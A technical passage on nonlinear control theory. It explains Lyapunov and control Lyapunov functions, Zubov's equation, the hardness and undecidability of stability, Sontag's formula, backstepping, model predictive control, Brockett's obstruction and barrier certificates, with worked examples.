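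Integrating the squared distance does not work for every system. For x' = −x³, the integral up to time t is ½ ln(1 + 2x²t), which grows without bound. Integrating the fourth power of the distance works, and gives x²/2 again. Massera proved that a suitable function of the distance always exists.

None of this helps to prove that an unfamiliar system is stable. Computing the integral requires the trajectory from every state for all future time, and anyone who had those trajectories would already know whether the system is stable. Peet remarks that a formula for the trajectories is almost impossible to find except for linear systems. Simulation can't supply them all either, since it covers only finitely many starting states for a finite time.

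Kellett compares the converse theorems to Claude Shannon's theorem on noisy communication channels, which gives designers a standard to aim for by proving that good codes exist, though it doesn't construct them. Jagt and Peet (2026) prove a stronger result in *Lyapunov Functions can Exactly Quantify Rate Performance of Nonlinear Differential Equations*. They show that, under suitable regularity conditions, for any ε between 0 and 1 there is a V that certifies the system's decay rate up to a factor of 1 − ε. A loose bound, like the one for the damped spring, therefore comes from the choice of V.

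### Zubov's equation and the whole region of attraction

A typical V certifies only part of the region of attraction. Vladimir Zubov found an equation whose solution marks all of it. Take a continuous function φ that is positive away from the origin, and let V be the integral of φ along the future trajectory. For a suitable φ, V is finite inside the region and tends to infinity at its boundary. The rescaled function W = 1 − e^(−V) then runs from 0 at the origin to 1 at the boundary. Since V' = −φ, the chain rule gives W' = −φe^(−V), or

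∇W · f = −φ(x)(1 − W), with W(0) = 0.

The equation contains no trajectories. Kellett states the theorem in both directions: the origin is asymptotically stable with region of attraction D exactly when, for some φ, the equation has a continuous solution that lies strictly between 0 and 1 in D away from the origin and tends to 1 at the boundary of D. (Kellett's version has an extra factor √(1 + ‖f‖²), which φ can absorb.)

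For x' = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is the interval (−1, 1), the solution is W = x² with φ = 2x²:

∇W · f = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²) = −2x²(1 − W).

W equals 1 exactly at ±1, where the corresponding V = −ln(1 − x²) is infinite. The condition W(0) = 0 is necessary because the constant W = 1 also satisfies the equation but gives no information about the region.

*Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (2023) points out that the bounded function W is easier to approximate numerically than a V that goes to infinity, and that one can extend W beyond the region of attraction.

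Zubov's equation is a partial differential equation that seldom has a closed-form solution, so researchers approximate the solution. *Data-Driven Computational Methods for the Domain of Attraction and Zubov's Equation* (2021) constructs it from trajectory data, and *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) trains a neural network to satisfy the equation. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) adapts the method to systems whose state includes a rotation. An approximate solution W does not prove stability until a verifier has checked that W decreases along the system's trajectories.

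### A stable polynomial system with no polynomial V

Computer searches usually look for a polynomial V, so it matters whether one exists. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, present a counterexample that they found with Miroslav Krstić:

x' = −x + xy, y' = −y.

The function V = ln(1 + x²) + y² proves that the origin is globally asymptotically stable. It is positive away from the origin and radially unbounded, and

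V' = 2x(−x + xy)/(1 + x²) − 2y².

Write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Completing the square gives

V' = −2(y² − sy + s) = −2[(y − s/2)² + s(1 − s/4)].

Both terms in the square brackets are at least zero, and they are both zero only when s = 0 and y = 0, which is the origin.

No polynomial can do the same job, because x may grow exponentially before it shrinks. The equations have the explicit solution

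x(t) = x₀e^(−t) exp(y₀(1 − e^(−t))), y(t) = y₀e^(−t).

A trajectory that starts at (k, 2k), with k > 1, therefore reaches (e^(2(k−1)), 2) at time ln k. For k = 10, it goes from (10, 20) to about (66 million, 2) in 2.3 units of time. A polynomial V grows at most like a power of k at the starting points, but exponentially in k at the later points, because V(x, 2) is a polynomial in x that tends to infinity. So for large k, V would have to rise along the trajectory. The logarithm prevents this rise. Along the trajectory from (10, 20), ln(1 + x²) + y² falls from about 405 to 40.

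Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) show in *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* that the same argument excludes ratios of polynomials. But the obstacle lies far from the origin. With V = x² + y², V' = −2x²(1 − y) − 2y², which is negative wherever y < 1, except at the origin. More generally, Ahmadi and Parrilo cite Peet's result that a polynomial V exists on bounded regions when convergence is exponential.

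Without exponential convergence, a polynomial V may not exist even near the origin. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) gives an example of degree seven in two variables. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler one:

x' = 4x³ − x²y − 6xy² − y³

y' = x³ + 4x²y + xy² − 6y³

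This system is homogeneous, meaning that every term has the same degree. Ahmadi had conjectured that every stable system of this kind has a polynomial V. In polar coordinates the equations become

r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin. Its distance r from the origin grows by a factor of about 34 twice in each turn, but over the full turn it shrinks by a factor of e^(2π), or about 535. The function V = r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) compensates for these swings and decreases throughout the motion, with V' = −2r²V.

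Liu and Fitzsimmons show why no homogeneous polynomial can compensate in the same way. On the unit circle, such a polynomial of degree 2N becomes a positive function p(θ), and V' ≤ 0 becomes

w = 1 − 5 cos 2θ − g ≥ 0, where g = p'/(2Np).

They compare the Fourier coefficients of these functions at frequency 2. The coefficient of 5 cos 2θ has size 5/2, so the sizes of the coefficients of w and g must add up to at least 5/2. But the coefficient of w has size at most 1, because w is never negative and has average 1, and the coefficient of g has size below 1, whatever the degree of the polynomial. The sum is therefore less than 2, a contradiction. Liu and Fitzsimmons also exclude every V with a convergent power series at the origin, by looking at the lowest-degree terms of the series.

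Ratios of polynomials do suffice for homogeneous systems. Ahmadi and El Khadir prove that every asymptotically stable one has a Lyapunov function of the form

V = p(x)/‖x‖^(2r),

where p is a homogeneous polynomial of degree 2r + 2. But r may have to be arbitrarily large, even when the dimension and degree of the system are fixed.

### Why stability is NP-hard for cubic systems

Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for polynomial systems of degree three. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide this for all such systems in time polynomial in the length of the input. "Strongly" means that this holds even if all the coefficients are small.

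The proof translates a logical puzzle into a system of equations. The puzzle consists of clauses with three entries each, and solving it means assigning true or false to each variable so that exactly one entry in each clause is true.

1. Represent true by 1 and false by 0. The expression xᵢ²(1 − xᵢ)² is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1, and (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)² then vanishes only if exactly one of the three variables is true.
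2. Add up such squares for all variables and clauses. The sum is zero somewhere exactly when the puzzle has a solution.
3. Introduce one more variable to make every term of degree four. The resulting polynomial V is positive away from the origin exactly when the puzzle has no solution.
4. Form the cubic system x' = −∇V(x), along which V' = −‖∇V‖².

Polynomials of this kind satisfy V = ¼x · ∇V, so if V is positive away from the origin, its gradient is zero only at the origin and V is a Lyapunov function. If V is zero at some other point, that point is a minimum of V, so the gradient is zero there and a system that starts there stays there. The system is therefore stable exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

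The construction of these systems supplies a candidate V, so the hard part is checking that V is positive. Ahmadi and Parrilo adapt the argument to other questions about cubic systems, such as whether every trajectory that starts within distance 1 of the origin converges, and whether any controller can stabilize the origin.

### Why stability is undecidable in general

NP-hardness concerns running time, whereas a problem is undecidable if no algorithm can always answer it correctly, however long it runs. In the 1970s, Vladimir Arnold conjectured that no algorithm can determine stability from the rational coefficients of a polynomial system once the degree and dimension are high enough. In 1993, da Costa and Doria proved that stability is undecidable for a wider class of systems, whose formulas may include sines and exponentials.

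Korda (2026), in *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, proved the conjecture for stability in Lyapunov's sense, with the help of AI systems and with a machine-checked proof of the main theorem. The proof starts from a computer program for which no algorithm can tell, for every input n, whether it eventually halts. For each n, Korda constructs a homogeneous polynomial system that is stable exactly when the program halts:

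1. In a homogeneous system, the path of the state's direction does not depend on its distance from the origin. The logarithm of the distance accumulates a quantity that depends only on the direction.
2. The direction imitates the program. It runs the program for a limited number of steps, then restarts it with a larger limit, and continues until the program halts.
3. Each restart adds to the distance.
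4. If the program halts after T steps, at most about T restarts occur from any starting state. The distance then grows by a bounded factor, so the origin is stable. If the program never halts, the restarts never end, and some trajectories that start arbitrarily close to the origin travel a fixed distance away.

This result already holds in five dimensions, but dimensions three and four remain open. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Shevchenko, Liu and Liu, 2026) settled the corresponding question for asymptotic stability, also with a machine-checked proof. The table shows which problem each result addresses.

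| Question | Systems | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic stability | Linear | Polynomial time | Ahmadi and Parrilo |
| Local exponential stability | Polynomial, any degree | Polynomial time | Ahmadi and Parrilo |
| Local or global asymptotic stability | Cubic, any number of variables | Strongly NP-hard | Ahmadi and Parrilo |
| Stability in Lyapunov's sense | Polynomial, five variables, some high degree | Undecidable | Korda |
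| Local or global asymptotic stability | Polynomial, any fixed degree from three up, enough variables | Undecidable | Shevchenko and colleagues |

For homogeneous systems, an algorithm can still prove asymptotic stability whenever it holds, but it runs forever otherwise. For each r = 0, 1, 2 and so on, it uses a method by Alfred Tarski to check in finite time whether a Lyapunov function of the form p(x)/‖x‖^(2r) exists. Ahmadi and El Khadir had left open whether one could compute an upper bound on r from the system's coefficients. The new theorem rules this out, because searching up to that bound would decide stability.

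### Success on particular systems

These theorems rule out a single method that works for every system in a class, but they don't prevent a stability proof for any particular system, by hand or by computer. For example, the Lyapunov function ½x² proves the stability of the cubic system x' = −x³ in one line. Ahmadi and Parrilo stress that a hardness result guarantees difficult cases only as the number of variables grows, and that it often gives no example of moderate size.

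Near an equilibrium, the hard cases arise only when the linear part does not determine stability. If the linear part is exponentially stable, solving the Lyapunov equation gives a local Lyapunov function V in polynomial time.

A search may succeed even when the linear part is zero. Ahmadi and Parrilo examine a homogeneous system of degree seven in two variables whose trajectories stretch out in eight directions as they wind around the origin. Their software found no V of degree two, four or six, which for a system of this form proves that no V of those degrees exists. At degree eight it found a Lyapunov function with nine terms. A higher degree does not always help, since another of their examples, a cubic system, has a homogeneous polynomial V of degree four but none of degree six.

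## How is a descent condition turned into a controller?

An engineer can choose a Lyapunov function V first and then choose inputs that make it decrease. This is often easier than guessing a controller and then looking for a V that proves the closed loop stable. Coron, Praly and Teel (1995), in *Feedback Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, call the V-first method Lyapunov design and date it to at least the early 1960s. It works for many systems, but others have no continuous controller that stabilizes them, even though suitable inputs can bring them to the equilibrium from any starting state.

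### Control Lyapunov functions

Most of the theory concerns systems of the form x' = f(x) + g(x)u, called control-affine, in which the input u enters linearly. For a candidate V, the chain rule gives

V' = a(x) + b(x)u, where a = ∇V · f and b = ∇V · g.

Here a is the rate at which V changes without any input, and b is the effect of one unit of input on that rate. A control Lyapunov function (CLF) is a continuously differentiable V that is positive away from the origin, radially unbounded, and such that at every state except the origin some input makes V' negative. Where b is not zero, a large enough input of the right sign always does this. The condition therefore only restricts states where the input has no effect on V:

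if b(x) = 0 and x ≠ 0, then a(x) < 0.

Consider a force u pushing a unit mass without friction, so that x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = u. With V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), V′ = a + bu, where a = x₁x₂ and b = x₂. Both are zero whenever the mass is at rest, even away from the origin, so V is not a CLF. Using V = x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², which has a mixed term, fixes this. Now b = x₁ + 2x₂, and where b is zero, a = −3x₂², which is negative except at the origin.

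A function that narrowly fails the test may still yield a controller. If a ≤ 0 everywhere, the input u = −b gives V' = a − b² ≤ 0, and LaSalle's invariance principle may then prove convergence to the origin. Kellett (2015), in *Complete Lyapunov Functions and Control*, gives the example x₁' = x₂, x₂' = −x₁ + x₁u. With V = ½(x₁² + x₂²), a is zero and b is x₁x₂, so u = −x₁x₂ gives V' = −x₁²x₂². This is zero on both axes, but the only trajectory that stays on them is the one at rest at the origin. Every trajectory therefore converges to the origin.

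### Artstein's theorem and Sontag's formula

A CLF guarantees a suitable input at each state separately. A controller also needs these inputs to fit together, because a rule that jumps about may not even have well-defined trajectories. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that for control-affine systems they do fit together:

- If the system has a CLF, some feedback u = k(x) that is continuous away from the origin makes the origin globally asymptotically stable.
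- There is such a feedback that is also continuous at the origin, with k(0) = 0, exactly when some CLF has the small control property. This means that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, at every state with 0 < ‖x‖ < δ, some input smaller than ε makes V fall.

By the converse theorems, a stable closed loop has a Lyapunov function, which is also a CLF for the system. To build a controller from a CLF V, Artstein covered the state space with small patches, chose a fixed input for each patch that makes V fall there, and blended these inputs with smooth weights. Because V' is linear in u, a weighted average of inputs that each make V' negative also makes V' negative.

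This proof does not give a practical formula. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, supplied one:

1. Fix a state x and treat a and b as the constants of a one-variable linear system, z' = az + bu.
2. Look for the input that minimises the total of u² + qz² over all future time, where q is a weight. The solution is u = −bpz, where p is the positive root of the Riccati equation b²p² − 2ap − q = 0.
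3. Use the coefficient −bp as the input of the original system. Solving for p gives V' = a − b²p = −√(a² + qb²).
4. Set q = b². The input then becomes relatively expensive where b is small, which keeps it small there.

The result is

u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0,

and along the closed loop V' = −√(a² + b⁴). The division by b does no harm away from the origin, because a is negative where b vanishes, and u then tends to zero as b does.

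The exponent 4 affects whether the controller is continuous at the origin. Sontag first sets q = 1, which puts b² under the root, and warns that this version may be discontinuous there. For the system x' = u with V = ½x², a = 0 and b = x. The b² version gives u = −1 for every positive x and u = +1 for every negative x, so it jumps at the origin, while the b⁴ version gives u = −x, which is continuous. Kellett's slides print the b² version, which makes V decrease but does not ensure the continuity at the origin that Artstein's theorem guarantees.

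For the unstable system x' = x³ + u with V = ½x², a is x⁴ and b is x. The formula gives

u = −x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1), so x' = −x√(x⁴ + 1).

Near the origin, the closed loop behaves like x' = −x. Far from it, the closed loop converges much faster, and |x| is below 1 by time ½ from any starting point.

A simpler controller, u = −x³ − x, cancels the cubic term and leaves x' = −x. But if the motor delivers only 90% of the requested input, this controller gives x' = 0.1x³ − 0.9x, which diverges from any start beyond ±3. Sontag's formula tolerates much larger errors. Even with half the requested input, it gives V' = ½(a − √(a² + b⁴)), which is negative wherever b ≠ 0. Where b = 0, the input has no effect on V'.

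If the input is limited so that |u| can't exceed 1, no input makes ½x² fall when |x| ≥ 1, because the cubic term is at least as strong as the motor. Only starting points between −1 and 1 can be brought to the origin. Coron and colleagues report Lin and Sontag's version of the formula for inputs with a fixed bound. It requires a V that some input within the bound can make fall.

### The smallest input that works

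Sontag's formula applies an input wherever b is not zero, even if V is already falling fast. Randy Freeman and Petar Kokotović proposed using only as much input as a required rate of descent demands. Primbs, Nevistić and Doyle (2000), in *A Receding Horizon Generalization of Pointwise Min-Norm Controllers*, describe the method as an optimization problem that the controller solves at each state:

minimise |u|² subject to a(x) + b(x)u ≤ −σ(x).

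The designer chooses σ, a continuous function that is positive away from the origin and less than −a wherever b = 0. With one input, the solution is

u = 0 if a + σ ≤ 0, and u = −(a + σ)/b otherwise.

Without an input, the system x' = x − x³ + u has an unstable origin, and any nonzero state settles at 1 or −1. A controller can stabilize the origin by enforcing V' ≤ −x², where V = ½x². Since V' = x² − x⁴ + xu, this condition becomes xu ≤ x⁴ − 2x². The right-hand side is at least zero when |x| ≥ √2, so no input is needed there, and the controller applies u = x³ − 2x otherwise. The table compares this controller with one that uses u = x³ − 2x everywhere, which cancels the nonlinearity and gives x' = −x.

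| State x | Velocity without input | Cancelling input | Minimum-norm input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | −0.875 | −0.875 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | −24 | 21 | 0 |

At x = 3, the system moves back toward zero at speed 24 without control, and the cancelling controller uses an input of 21 to slow it to 3. The minimum-norm controller applies no input there, and the state reaches √2 in 0.29 units of time instead of 0.75.

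Choosing σ = √(a² + b⁴) gives Sontag's formula again. Primbs and colleagues add that, under technical conditions, every minimum-norm controller is also optimal over the long run for some meaningful cost function that the designer never specified.

With several inputs, or with limits on them, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. *Pointwise Minimum Norm Control Laws for Hybrid Systems* (2020) extends the method to systems whose state can jump as well as change continuously. A designer can add a barrier condition for safety to the same program. However, *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) shows that the combination may create unwanted equilibria that attract the state.

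### Backstepping

These formulas need a CLF, and there is no systematic way to find one for every nonlinear system. Backstepping constructs V and a controller together when the input reaches some states only through others. A two-state example is

x₁' = x₁² + x₂, x₂' = u.

Without an input, the trajectory from (1, 0) goes to infinity at time 1. The obvious candidate ½(x₁² + x₂²) is not a CLF, because when x₂ = 0 its rate of change is x₁³ whatever the input, so it grows if x₁ is positive.

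1. Treat x₂ as if it were the input of the first equation. Setting x₂ = −x₁ − x₁² would give x₁' = −x₁, with ½x₁² as a Lyapunov function.
2. In fact x₂ is a state, and the controller cannot set it directly. Let z = x₂ + x₁ + x₁² be its deviation from the desired value. Then x₁' = −x₁ + z.
3. Penalise the deviation too, with V = ½x₁² + ½z². Since z' = u + (1 + 2x₁)(z − x₁),

   V' = −x₁² + z[x₁ + u + (1 + 2x₁)(z − x₁)].

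4. Choose u so that the square bracket equals −z:

   u = −x₁ − z − (1 + 2x₁)(z − x₁).

This gives V' = −x₁² − z² = −2V. From (1, 0), the controller starts with an input of −6. At first x₁ rises to about 1.15, because x₂ takes time to become negative enough to make x₁ fall. V decreases throughout, from 2.5 towards zero.

If u is itself a state driven by a further input, the same step can be repeated, along a chain of any length. The formulas grow quickly because each step differentiates the previous step's rule.

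The first step also cancels x₁² exactly, which requires knowing its coefficient. Suppose the term is θx₁² and the designer knows only that θ lies between −1 and 1. A cubic term can then outweigh it. With x₂ = −x₁ − x₁³,

(½x₁²)' = −x₁²(1 − θx₁ + x₁²) ≤ −½x₁²(1 + x₁²),

because |θx₁| is at most ½(1 + x₁²). The later steps need similar care.

Once backstepping has produced V, the designer can discard the backstepping controller and use V with another method. In the state (−2, −1), for instance, the backstepping controller applies an input of 10, and V falls at a rate of 5. With no input, V would fall at a rate of 15, so a minimum-norm controller that must satisfy V' ≤ −2V applies no input. For systems without a suitable chain structure, researchers also search for a CLF numerically, recently with neural networks.

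### The cost-to-go as a Lyapunov function

Optimal control supplies a V from a different source. Suppose that running the system costs q(x) + u² per unit of time, where q is positive away from the origin. The cost-to-go V*(x) is the smallest total cost from state x over all future time. Along an optimal trajectory, the cost still to come shrinks by exactly the cost just incurred:

V*' = −q(x) − u².

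If V* is finite and continuously differentiable, it is therefore a Lyapunov function for the optimal closed loop. It resembles Massera's integral along the future trajectory, except that the trajectory now results from the optimal control. The term q is essential because a cost on the input alone is minimized by applying no input, even when the system is unstable. The argument also assumes an undiscounted cost, since with discounting V* can increase along the optimal trajectory.

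The cost-to-go satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation: the smallest value of q + u² + ∇V* · (f + gu) over all inputs u is zero. The minimising input is u = −½∇V* · g, which turns the equation into

q + ∇V* · f − ¼(∇V* · g)² = 0.

For a linear system with a quadratic cost, V* is quadratic and the equation reduces to an algebraic equation for the matrix that defines V*. For nonlinear systems in general, Primbs and colleagues consider the equation too hard to solve exactly.

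In one dimension it is easy. For x' = x³ + u with cost x² + u², write p for the slope of V*. The equation becomes x² + px³ − ¼p² = 0, and the root with the same sign as x is p = 2x³ + 2x√(x⁴ + 1). The optimal input is

u = −½p = −x³ − x√(x⁴ + 1),

which is exactly what Sontag's formula gave. Primbs and colleagues explain the match. They replace b⁴ in the formula with q(x)b² and show that the result is optimal whenever the CLF has sublevel sets of the same shape as those of the cost-to-go. In this example q equals b², and the sublevel sets of both functions are intervals centred on zero.

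### Model predictive control and the terminal cost

Model predictive control plans from the current state instead of solving the equation for all states at once. At each sampling time, the controller computes the plan that minimizes the objective over a finite horizon T, applies the beginning of the plan, then measures the state and plans again. Engineers value the method because it handles limits on inputs and states directly.

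Minimising cost over a finite horizon doesn't guarantee stability. For example, a controller for x' = x + u that continuously replans to minimise the integral of x² + u² over a fixed horizon applies u = −px, where p rises from 0 towards 1 + √2 as the horizon lengthens. The closed loop x' = (1 − p)x is stable only if p exceeds 1, which requires a horizon longer than about 0.62. With a shorter horizon, the controller uses too small an input because most of the benefit of a larger one would come after the horizon ends.

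A terminal cost, which penalizes the plan's final state, corrects this. The simple controller u = −2x gives x' = −x, and its total cost from state x is 2.5x². Adding 2.5x(T)² to the plan's cost puts p between 2.41 and 2.5 for any horizon, so the closed loop is stable.

Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, use the same idea for nonlinear systems with limited inputs. They require every plan to end in a terminal region around the origin, where a known local controller works. The terminal cost F must be at least what the local controller would spend from there on, and under that controller F must fall at least as fast as running costs accumulate. The Lyapunov function is J(x), the cost of the best plan from x, including F:

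1. Suppose the controller follows its best plan for a short time d. If the model is exact, the system arrives at the state that the plan predicted.
2. One possible new plan is to keep the rest of the old one and add the local controller for a time d at the end.
3. This plan no longer includes the cost already incurred. The added piece has a running cost, but it lowers F by at least as much.
4. The new plan therefore costs at most J minus the cost incurred during d. The best new plan costs no more than this, so J falls.

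To find F, Chen and Allgöwer linearize the system at the origin, choose a stabilizing controller u = Kx for the linear part, and solve a Lyapunov equation for a matrix P. They add a margin κ to that equation to allow for the nonlinear terms. F is xᵀPx, and the terminal region is a sublevel set of F small enough that the nonlinear terms stay within the margin and Kx stays within the input limits. The system never runs u = Kx, which is used only to determine F and the region.

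If the first planning problem has a solution, so do all later ones, and the closed loop is asymptotically stable. Some earlier schemes required the plan to end exactly at the origin. Chen and Allgöwer object that satisfying this requirement exactly takes infinitely many iterations for a nonlinear system.

Primbs and colleagues combine planning with a control Lyapunov function (CLF), V. They require V to fall at a minimum rate along the part of the plan that the system carries out, and to be no higher at the end of the horizon than it would be under the minimum-norm controller. As the horizon shrinks to zero, the scheme becomes the minimum-norm controller, and under suitable conditions it approaches the optimal controller as the horizon grows. Any plan that satisfies the descent constraint keeps the system stable, so the computer can stop optimizing early if it runs out of time.

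### Systems that no continuous feedback can stabilize

In 1983 Roger Brockett found a condition that every system with a smooth stabilizing feedback must satisfy. Near the equilibrium, the available velocities must point in every direction. More exactly, every sufficiently small vector w must equal the velocity f(x, u) for some state x close to the origin and some control u. *Necessary conditions for stability and attractivity of continuous systems*, by Orsi, Praly and Mareels, shows that the condition remains necessary when the feedback is only continuous.

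The reason is topological. By the converse theorems, a stable closed loop x' = F(x) has a Lyapunov function, and F points inward on the boundary of a small sublevel set of that function. If a constant vector w is small enough, F − w also points inward everywhere on that boundary. A continuous vector field with this property must vanish somewhere inside the set, so F(x) = w at some point there.

A wheeled robot that cannot move sideways fails the test. Let (x₁, x₂) be its position, θ its heading, s its forward speed and ω its turning rate. Then

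x₁' = s cos θ, x₂' = s sin θ, θ' = ω.

When θ is near 0, the robot cannot have the velocity (0, ε, 0) for any nonzero ε, which at θ = 0 would be purely sideways movement. The cosine is positive there, so x₁' = 0 forces s = 0, which makes x₂' zero as well. Therefore no continuous rule that depends only on the robot's position and heading can make it settle at a given spot with a given heading, although a driver can still get it there by parallel parking.

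One way round the obstacle is to let the input depend on the clock as well as on the state. Coron and colleagues discuss a three-state system with the same defect,

x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₁u₂ − x₂u₁,

which a continuous feedback that varies periodically with time can stabilize globally. They state a theorem that covers a large class of systems which, like this one and the robot, stand still when the inputs are zero.

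*Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) extends the condition from single equilibria to sets of states, and derives a related condition for controllers that must keep a system away from dangerous sets.

Artstein's theorem is no help with such systems. A control-affine system that fails Brockett's test cannot have a CLF with the small control property, since the theorem would then supply a continuous feedback. Systems that are not control-affine can have a smooth CLF and still fail. Kellett's example is

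x₁' = u₂u₃, x₂' = u₁u₃, x₃' = u₁u₂.

At every state except the origin, some input makes V = ‖x‖² decrease. But x₃' is zero only when u₁ or u₂ is zero, and then x₁' or x₂' is zero too. The system therefore cannot have velocity (ε, ε, 0) for any nonzero ε, so no continuous feedback stabilizes it. The averaging step in Artstein's proof fails here because the average of two inputs that decrease V may not decrease it.

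### Nonsmooth functions and discontinuous feedback

Passing Brockett's test is not enough either. In an example known as Artstein's circles,

x₁' = (x₁² − x₂²)u, x₂' = 2x₁x₂u,

every velocity is available near the origin. The input moves the state along a circle that touches the x₁ axis at the origin, in one direction if u is positive and in the other if u is negative. (States on the axis move along the axis.) Both directions lead to the origin. Stability requires the state to take the short way round when it is just to the left or right of the origin, so u must have opposite signs on the two sides. As *The Stabilization Problem* explains, a continuous u must then be zero somewhere else on each circle, which creates an unwanted equilibrium.

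For the same reason, no differentiable CLF V exists. On each circle, V would be zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, so it would have a maximum. At that maximum, V's rate of change along the circle would be zero, so no input could make V fall.

A V with a sharp ridge has no such problem. Let V be the length of the shorter arc from the state to the origin. The two arcs are equally long at the point of the circle opposite the origin, where x₁ = 0, and V has a ridge there from which it falls in both directions. The controller

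u = −1 if x₁ > 0, and u = 1 if x₁ ≤ 0

always takes a shortest arc, and V falls at the rate ‖x‖².

At a ridge V has no gradient, so the descent condition uses a one-sided derivative: the limit of (V(x + hw) − V(x))/h as h shrinks to zero through positive values, where w is the velocity. V is a nonsmooth CLF if, at every state except the origin, some available velocity makes this derivative negative. *Existence of Lipschitz and Semiconcave Control-Lyapunov Functions* proves that, under mild conditions on f, every globally asymptotically controllable system has a CLF that may have corners but no jumps or infinite slopes. Globally asymptotically controllable means that each starting state has an input that drives it to the origin, without a large detour if the start is close. The paper also proves that the CLF can be chosen so that its corners away from the origin are all ridges like the one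 above, rather than valleys.

Clarke, Ledyaev and colleagues (1997) use such a CLF to build a controller. In *Asymptotic controllability implies feedback stabilization*, they prove that every asymptotically controllable system has a feedback, possibly discontinuous, that globally stabilizes it. They smooth the CLF slightly, choose the best input for the smoothed function at each state, and repeat this to bring the state into smaller and smaller neighbourhoods of the equilibrium. A feedback with jumps can therefore park the robot.

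A discontinuous rule also needs a definition of what counts as a trajectory, and the theorem depends on that choice. Clarke and colleagues use "sample and hold", in which the controller measures the state, computes an input, and holds it until the next measurement. *Global Stabilization for Systems Evolving on Manifolds* (Malisoff, 2004) extends their result under the same definition to systems whose states include angles or rotations. On Artstein's circles, a state on the ridge moves to one side during the first interval, and the controller then keeps moving it in that direction.

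Aleksei Filippov's older definition of a solution allows any average of the velocities that the rule prescribes nearby. On the ridge these velocities are opposite and average to zero, so a trajectory that stays there forever also counts as a solution, and stability fails. Coron and colleagues state a general theorem that if a discontinuous feedback stabilizes a control-affine system in Filippov's sense, then some continuous feedback does too. Under that definition, allowing jumps in the feedback therefore does not help stabilize such systems, including the robot. Ryan (2002) shows in *Asymptotic Behaviour of Feedback Controlled Systems* that Brockett's obstacle similarly persists for a broad class of nonsmooth feedbacks.

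Coron and colleagues defend Filippov's definition because arbitrarily small measurement errors can produce motions very close to his trajectories. On the ridge, errors that keep reversing the measured sign of x₁ could hold the state in place. With sample and hold, the state can move clear of the ridge between measurements if the errors are small enough compared with the distance it covers. For control-affine systems, *Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input-to-State Stabilization* (Malisoff, Rifford and Sontag, 2004) constructs feedbacks that tolerate small measurement errors and limit the effect of errors in the applied input.

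## How does a descent condition prove safety?

A system is safe if it never enters certain bad states, such as a collision. To prove this, engineers choose a function h that is nonnegative on the safe set and negative everywhere else, and limit how fast h may fall so that it never drops below zero. A controller can enforce this limit while the system runs by correcting any proposed input that would violate it. However, the correction may keep the system from reaching its goal, and the motors or brakes may be too weak to carry it out.

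### Safety and stability are different properties

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport introduced the notion of safety for computer programs in 1977. A safety property means that bad things do not happen, and a liveness property means that good things eventually happen. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) apply this distinction to control in *Control Barrier Functions*. Asymptotic stability is a liveness property because the system eventually approaches its equilibrium. Safety corresponds to an invariant set, which the system never leaves.

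Stability does not imply safety, nor does safety imply stability. The system x' = −x is globally exponentially stable, but a trajectory that starts at 3 passes through every state between 3 and 0, so it is unsafe if the states between 1 and 2 are dangerous. Conversely, suppose a system has x₁' = x₁ and x₂' = −x₂, and the dangerous states are those with x₂ ≥ 2. A trajectory that starts with |x₂| ≤ 1 stays safe forever, although x₁ may grow without bound.

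A Lyapunov function V proves safety if one of its sublevel sets contains the starting state and no dangerous states. But the descent condition is stricter than safety requires. It also makes every smaller sublevel set invariant, so the system can never move to a higher value of V, even when it is far from danger.

### Nagumo's condition on the boundary

To leave the safe set {h ≥ 0}, a trajectory has to cross its edge, where h = 0. In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo found conditions for invariance that, for a set of this kind, reduce to one inequality on the edge. The set is invariant exactly when

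h' ≥ 0 at every state where h = 0.

This form of the theorem needs two further assumptions. First, the gradient of h must be nonzero on the edge of the safe set. If h = −x³ and x' = 1, the safe set is x ≤ 0 and h' = −3x², which is zero at the edge, but the system still crosses it. Second, the equation of motion must have only one solution from each starting state. If x' = 2√|x| and h = −x, the velocity is zero at the edge x = 0, so a system that starts there can stay there, but it can also follow x = t², which leaves the safe set.

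*Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) covers this second difficulty. If the rule of motion is only continuous, a tangency condition on the edge of the set ensures only that some solution stays in the set for a while. If the rule also satisfies a Lipschitz condition, every solution stays. The strict inequality h' > 0 on the edge keeps every solution in the set even without the Lipschitz condition.

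### Barrier certificates

In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, turned the boundary condition into a method of verification. Given a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, a barrier certificate is a function B such that

- B > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B' ≤ 0 wherever B = 0.

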